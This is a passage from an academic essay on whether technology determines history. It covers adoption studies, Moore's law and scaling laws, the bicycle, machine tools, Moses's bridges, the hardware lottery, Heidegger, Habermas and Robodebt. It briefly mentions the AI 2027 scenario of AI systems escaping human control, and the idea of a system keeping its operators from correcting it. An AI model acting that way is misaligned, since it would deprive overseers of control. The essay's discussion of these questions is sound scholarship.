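where n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's average share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything.

Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in the concentration index, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise in the average adoption rate from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Milner and Solstad found smaller differences for comparable changes in war, civil war or democracy. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This pattern, called Granger causality, is evidence about timing, and Milner and Solstad say that it can't establish cause by itself.

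Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, made the relationship about 20% stronger. One would expect this if governments were thinking about their security.

The results also bear on Dafoe's claim about scale. In yearly world averages, concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the pace of adoption. For single technologies in single countries, the main model accounts for only about 9%, even though it includes several other factors. These figures show how much of the variation local causes could still explain, but they don't prove Dafoe right, because averaging removes local noise and would make any worldwide cause look stronger.

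The main weakness is that the index has only one value a year for the whole world, so the study has more than 80,000 observations of adoption but only 188 of concentration, and neighbouring years are very alike. Anything else that changed worldwide in the same decades could explain the result, although it held after controls for the Cold War, the years after the world wars and the pace of invention. The index also counts steel and energy, which are partly products of technology, but Milner and Solstad got much the same result without them.

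They also present a case study of Sweden, whose parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century. Private schemes had failed, and opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the parliament that met the following month soon decided on large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building them. The Swedes had known for years that railways could carry troops, so they learned nothing new about the technology from the war. The war may have created the demand for railways or given people who already wanted them an argument that could win a vote.

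Milner and Solstad studied adoption, and they found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for these twenty technologies. Their evidence therefore supports the idea that rivalry makes governments adopt existing technology faster. It does not show that inventions come in a fixed order, or that any government had no choice. Countries still adopted technology in calmer periods, but more slowly.

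### Whether the future of AI is already written

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much stronger claim than Dafoe's. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, because physics limits what works and economic incentives reward whoever builds it. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

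Barnett and colleagues infer, partly from cases of independent invention, that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, but like the discoverers of backpropagation, they had learned the same science. The Aztecs are a better test because their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

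In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who co-founded another AI company, Workshop Labs, replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that the Aztecs had no suitable draught animals, but their porters could have pushed wheelbarrows. The Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. Drago concludes that either societies choose which technologies to pursue or the best technology often fails to appear. Both possibilities are a problem for Mechanize's argument. They are less of a problem for Dafoe's, because the Aztec state fell when it met Spaniards with steel and horses, though smallpox and the Spaniards' many local allies were also major causes.

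Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies. They say that America could give up most of its expansion of nuclear power because it had coal and gas as alternatives, but that nuclear weapons have no substitute and several countries built them despite international opposition. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to bring any competitive advantage. So they expect restraint to fail only when a technology offers quick and overwhelming gains.

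Drago calls this unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say afterwards that a technology people gave up was not decisive. The objection is fair, but the claim could be made testable by estimating the advantages of a range of technologies before knowing what became of them, and then checking whether people ever gave up the ones with the highest estimates. Barnett and colleagues instead choose examples whose outcomes they already know.

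Their argument about AI depends on competition. A cleaner with a better vacuum can clean only one room at a time, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think that in the long run, firms that keep people involved will lose to firms that don't in nearly every kind of work. This repeats the growth example with a much larger difference in growth. The argument holds if the robots are cheap and reliable enough, if customers don't prefer a person, and if governments allow the robots to compete. AI companies paused some training in 2026, but only for weeks, which is weak evidence about whether they could give up full automation.

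Barnett and colleagues also say that full automation would be desirable, and they end by advertising for software engineers to help accelerate it. Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something inevitable. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can still choose whether to hasten the outcome. Keller, who is more sympathetic to determinism than most, makes a better criticism in *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller points out that, although something can be both inevitable and terrible, they spend about a paragraph and a half on the claim that a highly automated world would be good and give no evidence for it.

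If people can change when a technology arrives, they may also be able to change which of two technologies arrives first. Dafoe points out that nobody needed a car to invent the seat belt, so engineers could have had it ready before cars arrived. He calls changing the order in this way differential technological development, and thinks it is important but doubts that it is easy. Someone has to identify two paths that would both work, and then foresee where each leads. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels. Dafoe suspects that early investment usually changes less than people hope. He argues that even if nobody had found the basic ideas behind neural networks early, someone would probably have found them once computation became cheap.

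### Trends that firms plan around

Dafoe's other evidence is that some trends in technology are very steady. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, which means a 32-fold increase in a decade. The industry kept up roughly this pace for many years, through recessions and changes of government. This regularity is hard to explain if technology simply follows what people want.

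Dafoe calls scaling laws this generation's version of Moore's law. A scaling law relates the error of a machine learning system to the resources that go into training it. For a language model, a common form is

L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ,

where C is the amount of computation, L is the model's average error in predicting text, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, close to a value that OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11%. Halving the error takes about a million times as much. But modest reductions in error have gone with large improvements in what the systems can do. A co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, says that the scaling laws delivered on their promise.

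Scaling laws and Moore's law are evidence for different things. A firm can use a scaling law to predict roughly what it will get from a given amount of computation, but not whether anyone will pay for it. If every AI company stopped buying processors, the scaling law would still be true, but the models would stop growing. Moore's law describes change from year to year, so it depends on thousands of decisions to keep investing.

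The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that trends like Moore's law persist partly because people believe in them. A chip maker that expects its rivals to double the density of their chips in two years sets its own schedule to match. Its suppliers design equipment for the same date, and its customers plan products that need the new chips. From 1992 the American semiconductor industry published shared roadmaps. Dotson (2015) raises the related concern that citizens are less likely to demand a say in a technology if they think it is unavoidable.

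However, people's beliefs and plans can sustain a trend only if physics permits it. Intel also expected the clock speeds of its processors to keep rising, but the chips ran too hot, and in 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium.

MacKenzie's point is also more compatible with Dafoe's than it looks, because the chip makers' belief in Moore's law was largely a belief about their competitors. A single firm that stopped believing in it in 1995 would probably have lost its customers. If the whole industry had planned on doubling transistor counts every three years, each firm could have kept to that slower schedule, at least until one saw a profit in moving faster.

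## The case that people and institutions decide

Physics limited how fast chip makers could shrink their components, but people in the industry wrote the roadmaps, and they could have planned a slower pace. Historians and sociologists who defend social shaping study such decisions. They hold that social groups, interests and institutions decide what a technology becomes. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave this view its best-known method, the social construction of technology, and its best-known example, the bicycle.

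### The bicycle

The method comes from the sociology of science. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Pinch and Bijker endorse the sociologist David Bloor's rule that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. In the early 1900s, some physicists who believed in X-rays also believed in N-rays, which do not exist. A historian who follows Bloor can't explain the belief in X-rays just by saying that they are real. Similarly, Pinch and Bijker would not let a historian explain a machine's success just by saying that it worked, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

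The researcher first identifies the relevant social groups, which in *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* are found by looking for people who speak of an artefact in the same way. The researcher then describes the artefact as each group sees it, follows the groups' disagreements until one design prevails, and looks to the wider society to explain why.

The typical bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a wheel 1.5 metres across carried the rider about 4.7 metres with each turn. A larger wheel was faster but put the rider higher up, and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, in *Revolutions that freed the masses*, notes that tipping was common. Athletic young men liked the Ordinary partly because it was dangerous. Few women rode it, and according to Guroff (2016), in *The Mechanical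 Horse*, people saw those who tried as acrobats, hussies or freaks. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the same bicycle was a "macho machine" to one group and an "unsafe machine" to the other. The first view called for a bigger wheel and the second for a lower seat.

A chain drive removed the conflict. One turn of the pedals moves the rider a distance of πd × (F/R), where d is the diameter of the rear wheel and F and R are the numbers of teeth on the front and rear sprockets. With a 0.7-metre wheel and twice as many teeth on the front sprocket as on the rear, the bicycle goes about 4.4 metres, nearly as far as the Ordinary, and the rider can put a foot on the ground. John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885 used this arrangement.

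Three years later John Boyd Dunlop patented an air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and many other people found the tyre ugly and impractical. Then riders on air tyres began to win races. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, explains that the tyre succeeded because it solved a different problem, the need for speed. After 1898 cyclists took air tyres and the low diamond-shaped frame for granted.

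But the tyre was faster on the roads of the time, and anyone with a stopwatch could check this. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, Van de Poel (2020) finds it striking that the model gives no independent place to technical knowledge or to what is feasible. The history of the bicycle makes most sense if groups decide what to value and physics then limits which designs can provide it. Cyclists could not settle by measurement whether to care more about speed than about looks. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, Paul Rosen objects that the method explains too little about the relevant groups themselves. A historian who studies only the groups that argued over a machine can also miss people whose views were never heard.

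Klein and Kleinman explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that, on this approach, any final design could have been different. A later episode gives some reason to doubt that claim. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the world hour record on a recumbent, a bicycle whose rider leans back with both feet in front. The next year the International Cycling Union excluded recumbents from its races. The decision helped to protect the upright design, but recumbents remained legal on the road and few people bought them. Ordinary riders may have followed racing fashion or had their own reasons.

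### Machine tools and machinists

Cyclists who disagreed about the Ordinary could buy different bicycles, but factory workers have to use the machines their managers buy. The American historian David Noble argued that this affects which machines engineers develop.

In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble (1979) compared two ways of automating the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. In record-playback, which General Electric invented in 1946 and 1947, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then repeated them to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer described the part's shape mathematically and converted the description into cutting commands. The two systems had similar mechanical and electronic components, but record-playback needed a machinist's skill for every new part, while numerical control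 moved much of that work to an office.

The United States Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argues that rival methods were just as promising, and that managers preferred numerical control partly because the rivals left skilled workers in control of production. *The politics of programming*, a blog post about his research, describes one rival, the Specialmatic, which a machinist could program on the factory floor with keys and dials.

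The Air Force also had a technical reason for its choice. It wanted aircraft parts with curved surfaces that no machinist could cut accurately by hand, and record-playback could only repeat what a machinist had done. A specialist in numerical control wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument "just does not work" for the machine tool industry. Still, most metal parts are simpler than a section of wing, and the Air Force's needs do not explain why firms neglected cheaper methods of making them. Nobody knows how good those methods would have become, because hardly anyone paid to improve them.

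### Winner's bridges

Winner argues more generally in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a design can settle a political dispute and go on doing so after its makers have died. One of his examples is Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, where McCormick spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines in the mid-1880s while he was fighting the moulders' union. Unskilled workers used the machines to make worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then he had destroyed the union. This is a problem for Ellul's claim that managers automatically choose the more efficient method, unless efficiency includes having a workforce that cannot strike.

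Winner's more famous example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography of the New York planner Robert Moses, writes that Moses ordered them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by public transport, would have trouble reaching the public park at Jones Beach.

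The German sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged this story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He pointed out that the rules already excluded buses and lorries from parkways, that low bridges were common on such roads, and that people could reach the beach by other routes. In his view, a bridge has no fixed politics, and its effects depend on who has the authority to say what it is for.

Some of Caro's evidence survives this criticism. One of Moses's aides told Caro that Moses wanted low bridges because a later legislature could repeal a rule much more easily than it could rebuild a bridge. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges on one of Moses's parkways and found them more than a foot lower, on average, than those on two similar parkways nearby. This supports Winner's claim about what Moses intended, but it is weaker evidence that the bridges kept people from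 the beach, since buses could take other roads.

Winner's argument doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knows of nobody who has called this a plot. He blames American agricultural colleges' long habit of doing research that favours big producers. Lawyers for a group of farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on such projects, and the university replied that accepting their argument would rule out all research with any practical use.

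Winner also discusses technologies that may need a particular kind of politics however they are designed. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1872 that the machinery of a big factory was more despotic than the capitalists who owned it, because workers would have to keep to the steam engine's hours even if they owned the mill themselves. Winner distinguishes this claim from the weaker one that a technology suits a certain kind of politics. Advocates of solar power, for example, say it suits local democracy.

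### Technological momentum

In Winner's view, people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, because investment, equipment and habit later fix the early decisions in place. Timing is also central to technological momentum, the historian Thomas Hughes's thesis that people can easily shape a technical system when it is young but find it hard to redirect once it is large.

Hughes first worked this out in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. Before the First World War the firm BASF learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure. Germany needed ammonia for explosives during the war, and the firm built enormous plants. After 1918 it still had the plants and engineers, so the engineers looked for other things to make with hydrogen at high pressure. They made methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s this petrol cost much more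 than imported fuel, but the company, now part of IG Farben, had invested too much to give it up easily. In December 1933 it signed a contract with Hitler's government that guaranteed a price for the petrol. The directors chose to sign, but they would have had much less reason to do so without fifteen years of investment.

Hughes thought that social constructivists are best at explaining young systems and determinists at explaining mature ones. His metaphor of momentum is a good one, because the same push changes the course of a lorry less than that of a bicycle moving at the same speed. A large enough push can still change a system's course, and Hughes thought that the oil embargo and environmental rules of the 1970s had done this to the American car industry. Van de Poel points out that much of what makes a system hard to change is social, including its organisation, its finances and the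 interests of powerful people.

The thesis would explain very little if historians inferred a system's momentum from the fact that nobody had managed to change it. A fair test would first measure the capital, employees and supporting laws of several systems, then check whether the larger ones resisted similar pressure for longer.

Momentum helps explain Winner's worry that people notice a technology's effects too late to reverse them easily. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge presented this as one side of a dilemma, the other being that people who act early do not yet know what the effects will be. Van de Poel suggests treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment and delaying commitment while people are still learning from it.

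### The hardware lottery

Machine learning researchers depend on the chip industry, a system that already has a great deal of momentum. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network, whose sudden success owed a good deal to demand for better-looking video games. Chip makers developed graphics processors for these games, which need many simple calculations at the same time, and neural networks happen to need the same thing. In 2012 a team at Google trained a very large network on a cluster with 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later a group at Stanford trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics processors.

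Hooker worries that this success now makes it harder for other approaches to compete. Chip makers design new processors around the operations that neural networks use most. An approach that needs different operations runs slowly on these processors, so it may lose a comparison it would have won on other hardware.

The economist Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how a lead of this kind can become permanent. Suppose that laboratories choose one after another between two chips, A and B. Half of them prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, but every laboratory that already uses a chip adds one point to its value, because users share software. If a laboratories use A and b use B, even a laboratory that prefers B will buy A once

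a − b > 10.

When the two kinds of laboratory arrive in random order, one chip gets this far ahead after 121 purchases on average, and everyone buys it from then on. This fits the path claim in its weak sense, because each laboratory made a sensible choice but none of them chose the result. A different order of arrival would still have changed the result.

Hooker's evidence is historical, and nobody can test it by rerunning the 1990s with different chips. A determinist might also say that the lottery was less random than it looks. Once overheating stopped manufacturers from raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s, they had to speed up chips by making them do more calculations at once, which would have helped neural networks even without demand from video games.

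### What talk of autonomous AI leaves out

People who describe AI as a force that arrives on its own leave out the people who chose the chips, the data and the objective. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) examine one version of this talk. People present deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as a kind of magic that science cannot yet explain, but also as accurate enough to reveal a person's identity, emotions or character. One of the paper's cases is an attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. An organisation can cite the claimed accuracy as a reason to use such a system, and the mystery as an excuse for not explaining the results.

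Campolo and Crawford conclude that this way of talking protects the makers from being held to account. Other critics find the same pattern in marketing. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that hype lets AI's promoters claim that they have built something very powerful but are not responsible for it. *Computational Determinism* (2024) argues that when technology companies call their products inevitable, their monopolies look like a result of computing rather than business decisions.

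The examples show that researchers talk this way, but not how often such talk helps a company avoid blame. Some of it is also honest. Campolo and Crawford quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that deep learning was still "a kind of magic" because nobody knew why it worked so well. But makers can be responsible for a product they don't understand. Manufacturers sold aspirin for about seventy years before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they were answerable for their tablets throughout.

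Determinist talk does not always make people passive, either. Technology and Society observes that in October 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders described AI much as if it were an outside force. But he also proposed higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay.

The Hungarian philosopher Mihály Héder gives determinism a more social meaning in *AI and the Resurrection of Technological Determinism* (2021). Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a small group can spread its choices widely and leave later generations little chance to choose again. Those generations would experience something like determinism, although identifiable people would have made the decision that caused it.

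The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for human control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and getting organisations to adopt them as separate stages. New models may appear every few months, but a hospital has to test a product, retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI systems.

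They later explained that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant or harmless. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI systems soon escaping human control. Both sides agreed that a much more capable system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The thesis therefore depends partly on what companies build. It also depends on organisations keeping their safeguards when competitors drop theirs, which Dafoe's theory gives some reason to doubt.

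### Domination as unchecked power

In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, the philosopher Jonne Maas (2025) gives a more exact account of the power behind these systems, using a definition of domination from republican political theory. By this definition, people are dominated when they live under an agent's uncontrolled power. On this view, freedom requires more than the absence of interference. A slave whose master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time.

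Maas divides the people around an AI system into the shapers, who develop and deploy it, and the affected, who use it or live with its results. The shapers' power is uncontrolled for three reasons. They make the important decisions, the systems are hard to explain and so leave gaps in accountability, and society offers few ways for the affected to contest the shapers' decisions.

The invented video platform shows how this differs from a complaint about bad results. Its managers could decide to recommend fewer alarming videos, and viewers might be much better off. But the managers could reverse that decision without asking anyone, so on Maas's definition the platform would still dominate the viewers. A clear explanation of the ranking wouldn't free them either, since they could understand it and still be unable to change it. They would need some control over it, for example through a regulator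 that could overrule the managers. Mitra (2026), in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, similarly urges researchers who study search and recommendation to ask who controls a platform, and not only whether its rankings are fair.

The recommender itself doesn't dominate anyone in this sense, because domination requires an agent and the recommender is a formula that the firm can replace. This supports the power claim about the people who command technology, but not about technology itself. The people affected may include most of humanity, so the claim can be true of humanity as a maker even if it is false of the firm.

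It is harder to say who has the power when engineers do not know what their system has learned. If a bank's system turns down applicants because of a pattern that nobody at the bank has noticed, no employee is deciding to treat them badly. But the bank chose to use the system and could stop, so it still has the power. Maas also considers structural accounts of domination, which look at the social arrangements that leave people exposed as well as a particular master's conduct. A system would itself be a plausible master only if it could pursue its own ends and keep its operators from correcting it.

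### Single decisions and large regularities

A determinist could accept all these case studies and still think they don't address the main point. The quarrel over wheels explains the shape of the bicycle, but it doesn't explain why so many countries adopted bicycles, and then cars, within a few decades of each other. This is Dafoe's point about scale. Historians also tend to choose technologies that people fought over, since an invention that every firm adopts without argument gives them little to write about.

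Winner, who is not a determinist, had a similar complaint. In an essay quoted in *Technology and Society*, he wrote that the constructivists' concepts help reconstruct past choices but seem "distinctly impotent" on the issues now facing society. In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, Hess (2015) thinks determinists are wrong to explain history by a single cause and to treat technology as if it came from outside society. But he agrees with Winner that scholars can avoid both mistakes and still take technology's effects seriously.

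Defenders of social shaping can reply that a broad pattern may have a large social cause. The Air Force used its own money to create a national market for numerical control, but a historian who looked only at sales figures might have thought the technology was spreading by itself.

Comparing countries is a better way to separate these explanations. Numerical control spread through Japan, West Germany and the Soviet bloc as well as the United States, and record-playback did not become the standard in any of them. This is a problem for Noble's explanation, because relations between managers and workers differed greatly among these countries, although their engineers could also have been copying the Americans. Around 1980 the sociologist Arndt Sorge and several colleagues compared British and West German firms that used computerised versions of these machines. The machines were much the same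 in both countries, but they did not determine who programmed them. The German firms more often let machinists write the programs, while the British firms more often gave the job to a separate department.

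## The case that technology takes over how people understand the world

The British and German managers Sorge compared made different decisions about similar machines. A philosopher could accept this and still ask what both groups took for granted, such as the idea that a workshop exists to make more parts per hour. If technology shapes such assumptions, it could dominate people who make every decision themselves, because some options would never occur to them. Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas each describe a version of this problem, and none of them thinks technology forces a particular outcome.

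### Husserl on methods without insight

Husserl, the German philosopher who founded phenomenology, argued in *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936) that mathematical physics grew out of ordinary practices such as measuring land. Surveyors wanted straighter lines and more exact corners, and geometers went on to reason about perfect lines and corners that nobody could draw. Galileo then treated nature as if it consisted of such shapes, and later scientists replaced the shapes with algebra. At each stage, people inherited a method that worked and could use it correctly without repeating the thinking behind it.

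School algebra contains a good example. The ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi asked which number satisfies x² + 10x = 39. In one of his diagrams, he drew a square with sides of length x and added a strip 5 wide to two of its sides, which made a shape with an area of 39. A 5-by-5 corner completes a larger square with an area of 64. The side of that square is 8, so x is 3. A modern pupil gets the answer from a formula,

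x = −5 ± √(25 + 39),

and doesn't have to draw anything. The formula also gives −13, which solves the equation but cannot be the side of a square.

Husserl accepted that science needs shortcuts of this kind. He compared a science that relies on them to a machine that anyone can learn to operate, and he worried that people might no longer be able to say what a method means or where it stops applying. He also worried that they might take the mathematical model for the real world and their everyday experience for a mere appearance of it. For example, an office worker who complains of the cold may be told that the room is at 21 degrees, as though this meant she could not be feeling cold.

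Programmers now rely on a similar shortcut. Software carries out backpropagation automatically, so they can train a network in a few lines of code without knowing the chain rule. Husserl's history assumes that somebody once understood the method. The discoverers of backpropagation did know why it worked, and a curious programmer can read their papers. But nobody has ever had the same insight into the parameters of a trained network, so although researchers can try to work out what some of them do, there is no forgotten reasoning to recover.

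### Blumenberg's reply

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg answered Husserl in a 1963 essay on the lifeworld and technisation. He argued that the loss of meaning Husserl described is a sacrifice scientists must make, because science is an endless task and their lives are short. A physicist who had to rebuild geometry from land measurement before using it would never reach a new result.

Blumenberg gives the example of a doorbell. A visitor who pulls the cord of a mechanical bell can feel the pull that makes the sound, while one who presses an electric button makes a movement that could just as well call a lift or start a machine. The visitor pressing the button understands less about what she is doing, but she doesn't miss that understanding, and the button soon seems ordinary to her.

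Blumenberg also has a different idea of the lifeworld. Held (2012), in *Denken ist Ausnahmezustand*, explains that he takes it to be a state of mind in which everything is self-evident. Technology can therefore create a lifeworld as well as disturb one, because people stop questioning any device that works for long enough. *Cristianesimo e mondo della vita*, an Italian article about Blumenberg, connects the 1963 essay with one from 1951, in which he had already described how the world lost its supposed naturalness and had given Christianity a crucial part in that history. If he was right, machines did not intrude on a previously natural world.

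Blumenberg's argument about doorbells is convincing, partly because a visitor soon notices when one fails. But a bank clerk who refuses a loan based on a computer's output may never learn that the applicant would have repaid it. So the harm of using technology without understanding it depends largely on whether people notice mistakes and whether anyone can find their causes.

### Heidegger's power station

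In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger agrees that technology is a human activity and a means to an end. But he thinks this definition misses the more important point that technology is also a way in which things show themselves to people.

Heidegger's main example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years. A hydroelectric plant uses the river's pressure to turn turbines and send electricity through a network of cables. The plant makes the Rhine a supplier of water power and determines what counts as important about it. Heidegger imagines someone objecting that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He replies that perhaps it is, but only as a sight that the holiday industry keeps available for tour groups.

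Heidegger calls whatever people hold ready for further use "standing-reserve". An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve because it is kept ready for take-off. He calls the modern tendency to let everything appear as standing-reserve "enframing". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that he feared people would lose the ability to appreciate other kinds of value, such as the value of a forest they regard as sacred.

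Heidegger contrasts the power station with the windmill, which uses the wind but does not store its energy. The contrast is less clear for water, because medieval millers dammed streams and kept the water in ponds until they needed it. He could reply that a mill pond served one village, while an electricity grid connects distant rivers and factories and makes them comparable in the same units. But that would be a difference of degree, and he presents it as one of kind.

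Heidegger thinks people belong to this order too, and he cites talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. He describes a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same paths his grandfather did. Whether he knows it or not, the forester now works at the command of a timber industry that seeks profit. The industry needs cellulose to make paper for newspapers and magazines, which in turn make public opinion available on demand. Yet Heidegger says that people never become mere standing-reserve, or stock held ready for use, because they also take part in ordering things as resources, as the forester does when he measures the timber.

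Heidegger calls the way things appear to people in a given age a "destining", and insists that it is "never a fate that compels". He means that nobody decided that rivers should appear as sources of power, and no law could reverse this. But people can notice that rivers can appear in other ways, and he thinks they become freer when they do. He rejects both pressing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the work of the devil.

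The danger is that people may stop noticing alternatives. Ellul's manager always picks the more efficient of two methods, whereas Heidegger asks why she looks for efficiency first. A council might vote freely on three sites for a dam without anyone suggesting that the valley should stay as it is. By Maas's definition the councillors are not dominated, because no agent has power over them, but their freedom to vote would still be worth less than it seemed.

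### Habermas on system and lifeworld

Heidegger traces the problem to the history of Western thought, while Habermas, a German philosopher and sociologist, traces it to institutions. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas distinguishes two ways people coordinate their actions.

People can settle what to do by talking until they agree. A woman who asks her flatmate to turn down his music because she has an exam implies that there is an exam, that the request is reasonable and that she means what she says. The flatmate can dispute any of these. Conversations like this both draw on and maintain what Habermas calls the lifeworld, a stock of shared convictions, norms and skills.

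The second way is to use money or administrative power, which work whether or not anyone is convinced. A shopper pays the baker and doesn't have to argue that she deserves the bread. A tax office can send a demand without persuading the taxpayer that the rate is fair. Habermas calls the parts of society that run this way the system. He thinks modern societies need it, since no city could organise its food supply by discussion. But he objects that money and power also spread into raising children, teaching, caring for people and public debate, which depend on people understanding and accepting one another's reasons. He calls this the colonisation of the lifeworld.

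An experiment in Israel suggests how this can happen. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late collections there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The likely explanation is that parents had felt they owed it to the teachers to be on time, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. The study was small, and fines often do reduce the behaviour they penalise. But it shows that payment can replace an understanding between people, which may not return when the payment ends.

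Feenberg has argued that Habermas should have counted technology as a third medium alongside money and administrative power, neither of which is a machine. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers down without giving them a reason to care about pedestrians.

### A debt notice in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. Its arithmetic shows what an automated decision can displace, although the scheme did not use machine learning. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits.

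Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lawfully claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the computer attributed A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, and calculated that the government had overpaid her. Unless she could supply old payslips or bank statements, the government demanded the money back. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

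Husserl would notice that officials were using a correct method of averaging without considering what the result meant, since an average matches what someone earned in a given fortnight only if her pay is steady. Heidegger would point out that ministers had already counted the expected debts as savings in the budget, so the government saw past claimants as a source of revenue.

Habermas's account best describes what the scheme removed. Staff had previously asked employers for pay records when the figures did not match, and they could discuss the discrepancy with the claimant. The student could have told an official that she had lost her job in December, and the official could have believed her. Under Robodebt, she could pay or search for documents, but she couldn't discuss whether averaging made sense.

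An instrumentalist would say that the formula was wrong and that the government should have used a better one. A better formula would have prevented most of the harm, but even a more accurate system could leave claimants unable to question the basis of a decision. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a learning system to pick out childcare benefit claims for checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who reviewed a high-scoring claim received no information about why it had scored highly. They therefore couldn't have explained the score to the parents.

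However, talking to officials does not always help people. An official may be prejudiced, and some people are much better than others at pleading their case. Many pensioners would rather receive an automatic payment than explain their circumstances to a stranger. Habermas can accept this, because he objects to the system only where people need reasons from one another. But he gives no precise rule for deciding where that is.

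### Shakeri on what training assumes

Someone chose the averaging rule in Robodebt, but in a learning system nobody writes the rule that connects the data to the decision. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, uses Heidegger to explain why this matters. Every science starts from a picture of what the world contains. Newton's picture included laws such as F = ma, which his critics could read and dispute. A trained network also treats some things as alike and ignores others, but its picture emerges from millions of small adjustments to its parameters. Shakeri calls this an "infrastructural metaphysics" because it affects what people treat as real or valuable, although nobody has stated or debated it.

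One of the paper's examples shows how an ordinary way of scoring errors can create such a picture. Suppose that an employer's system predicts how many hours a week each job applicant wants to work. Among applicants with a certain profile, half want 10 hours and half want 40. If the engineers score a prediction g by its squared error, the average score is

½(g − 10)² + ½(g − 40)² = (g − 25)² + 225.

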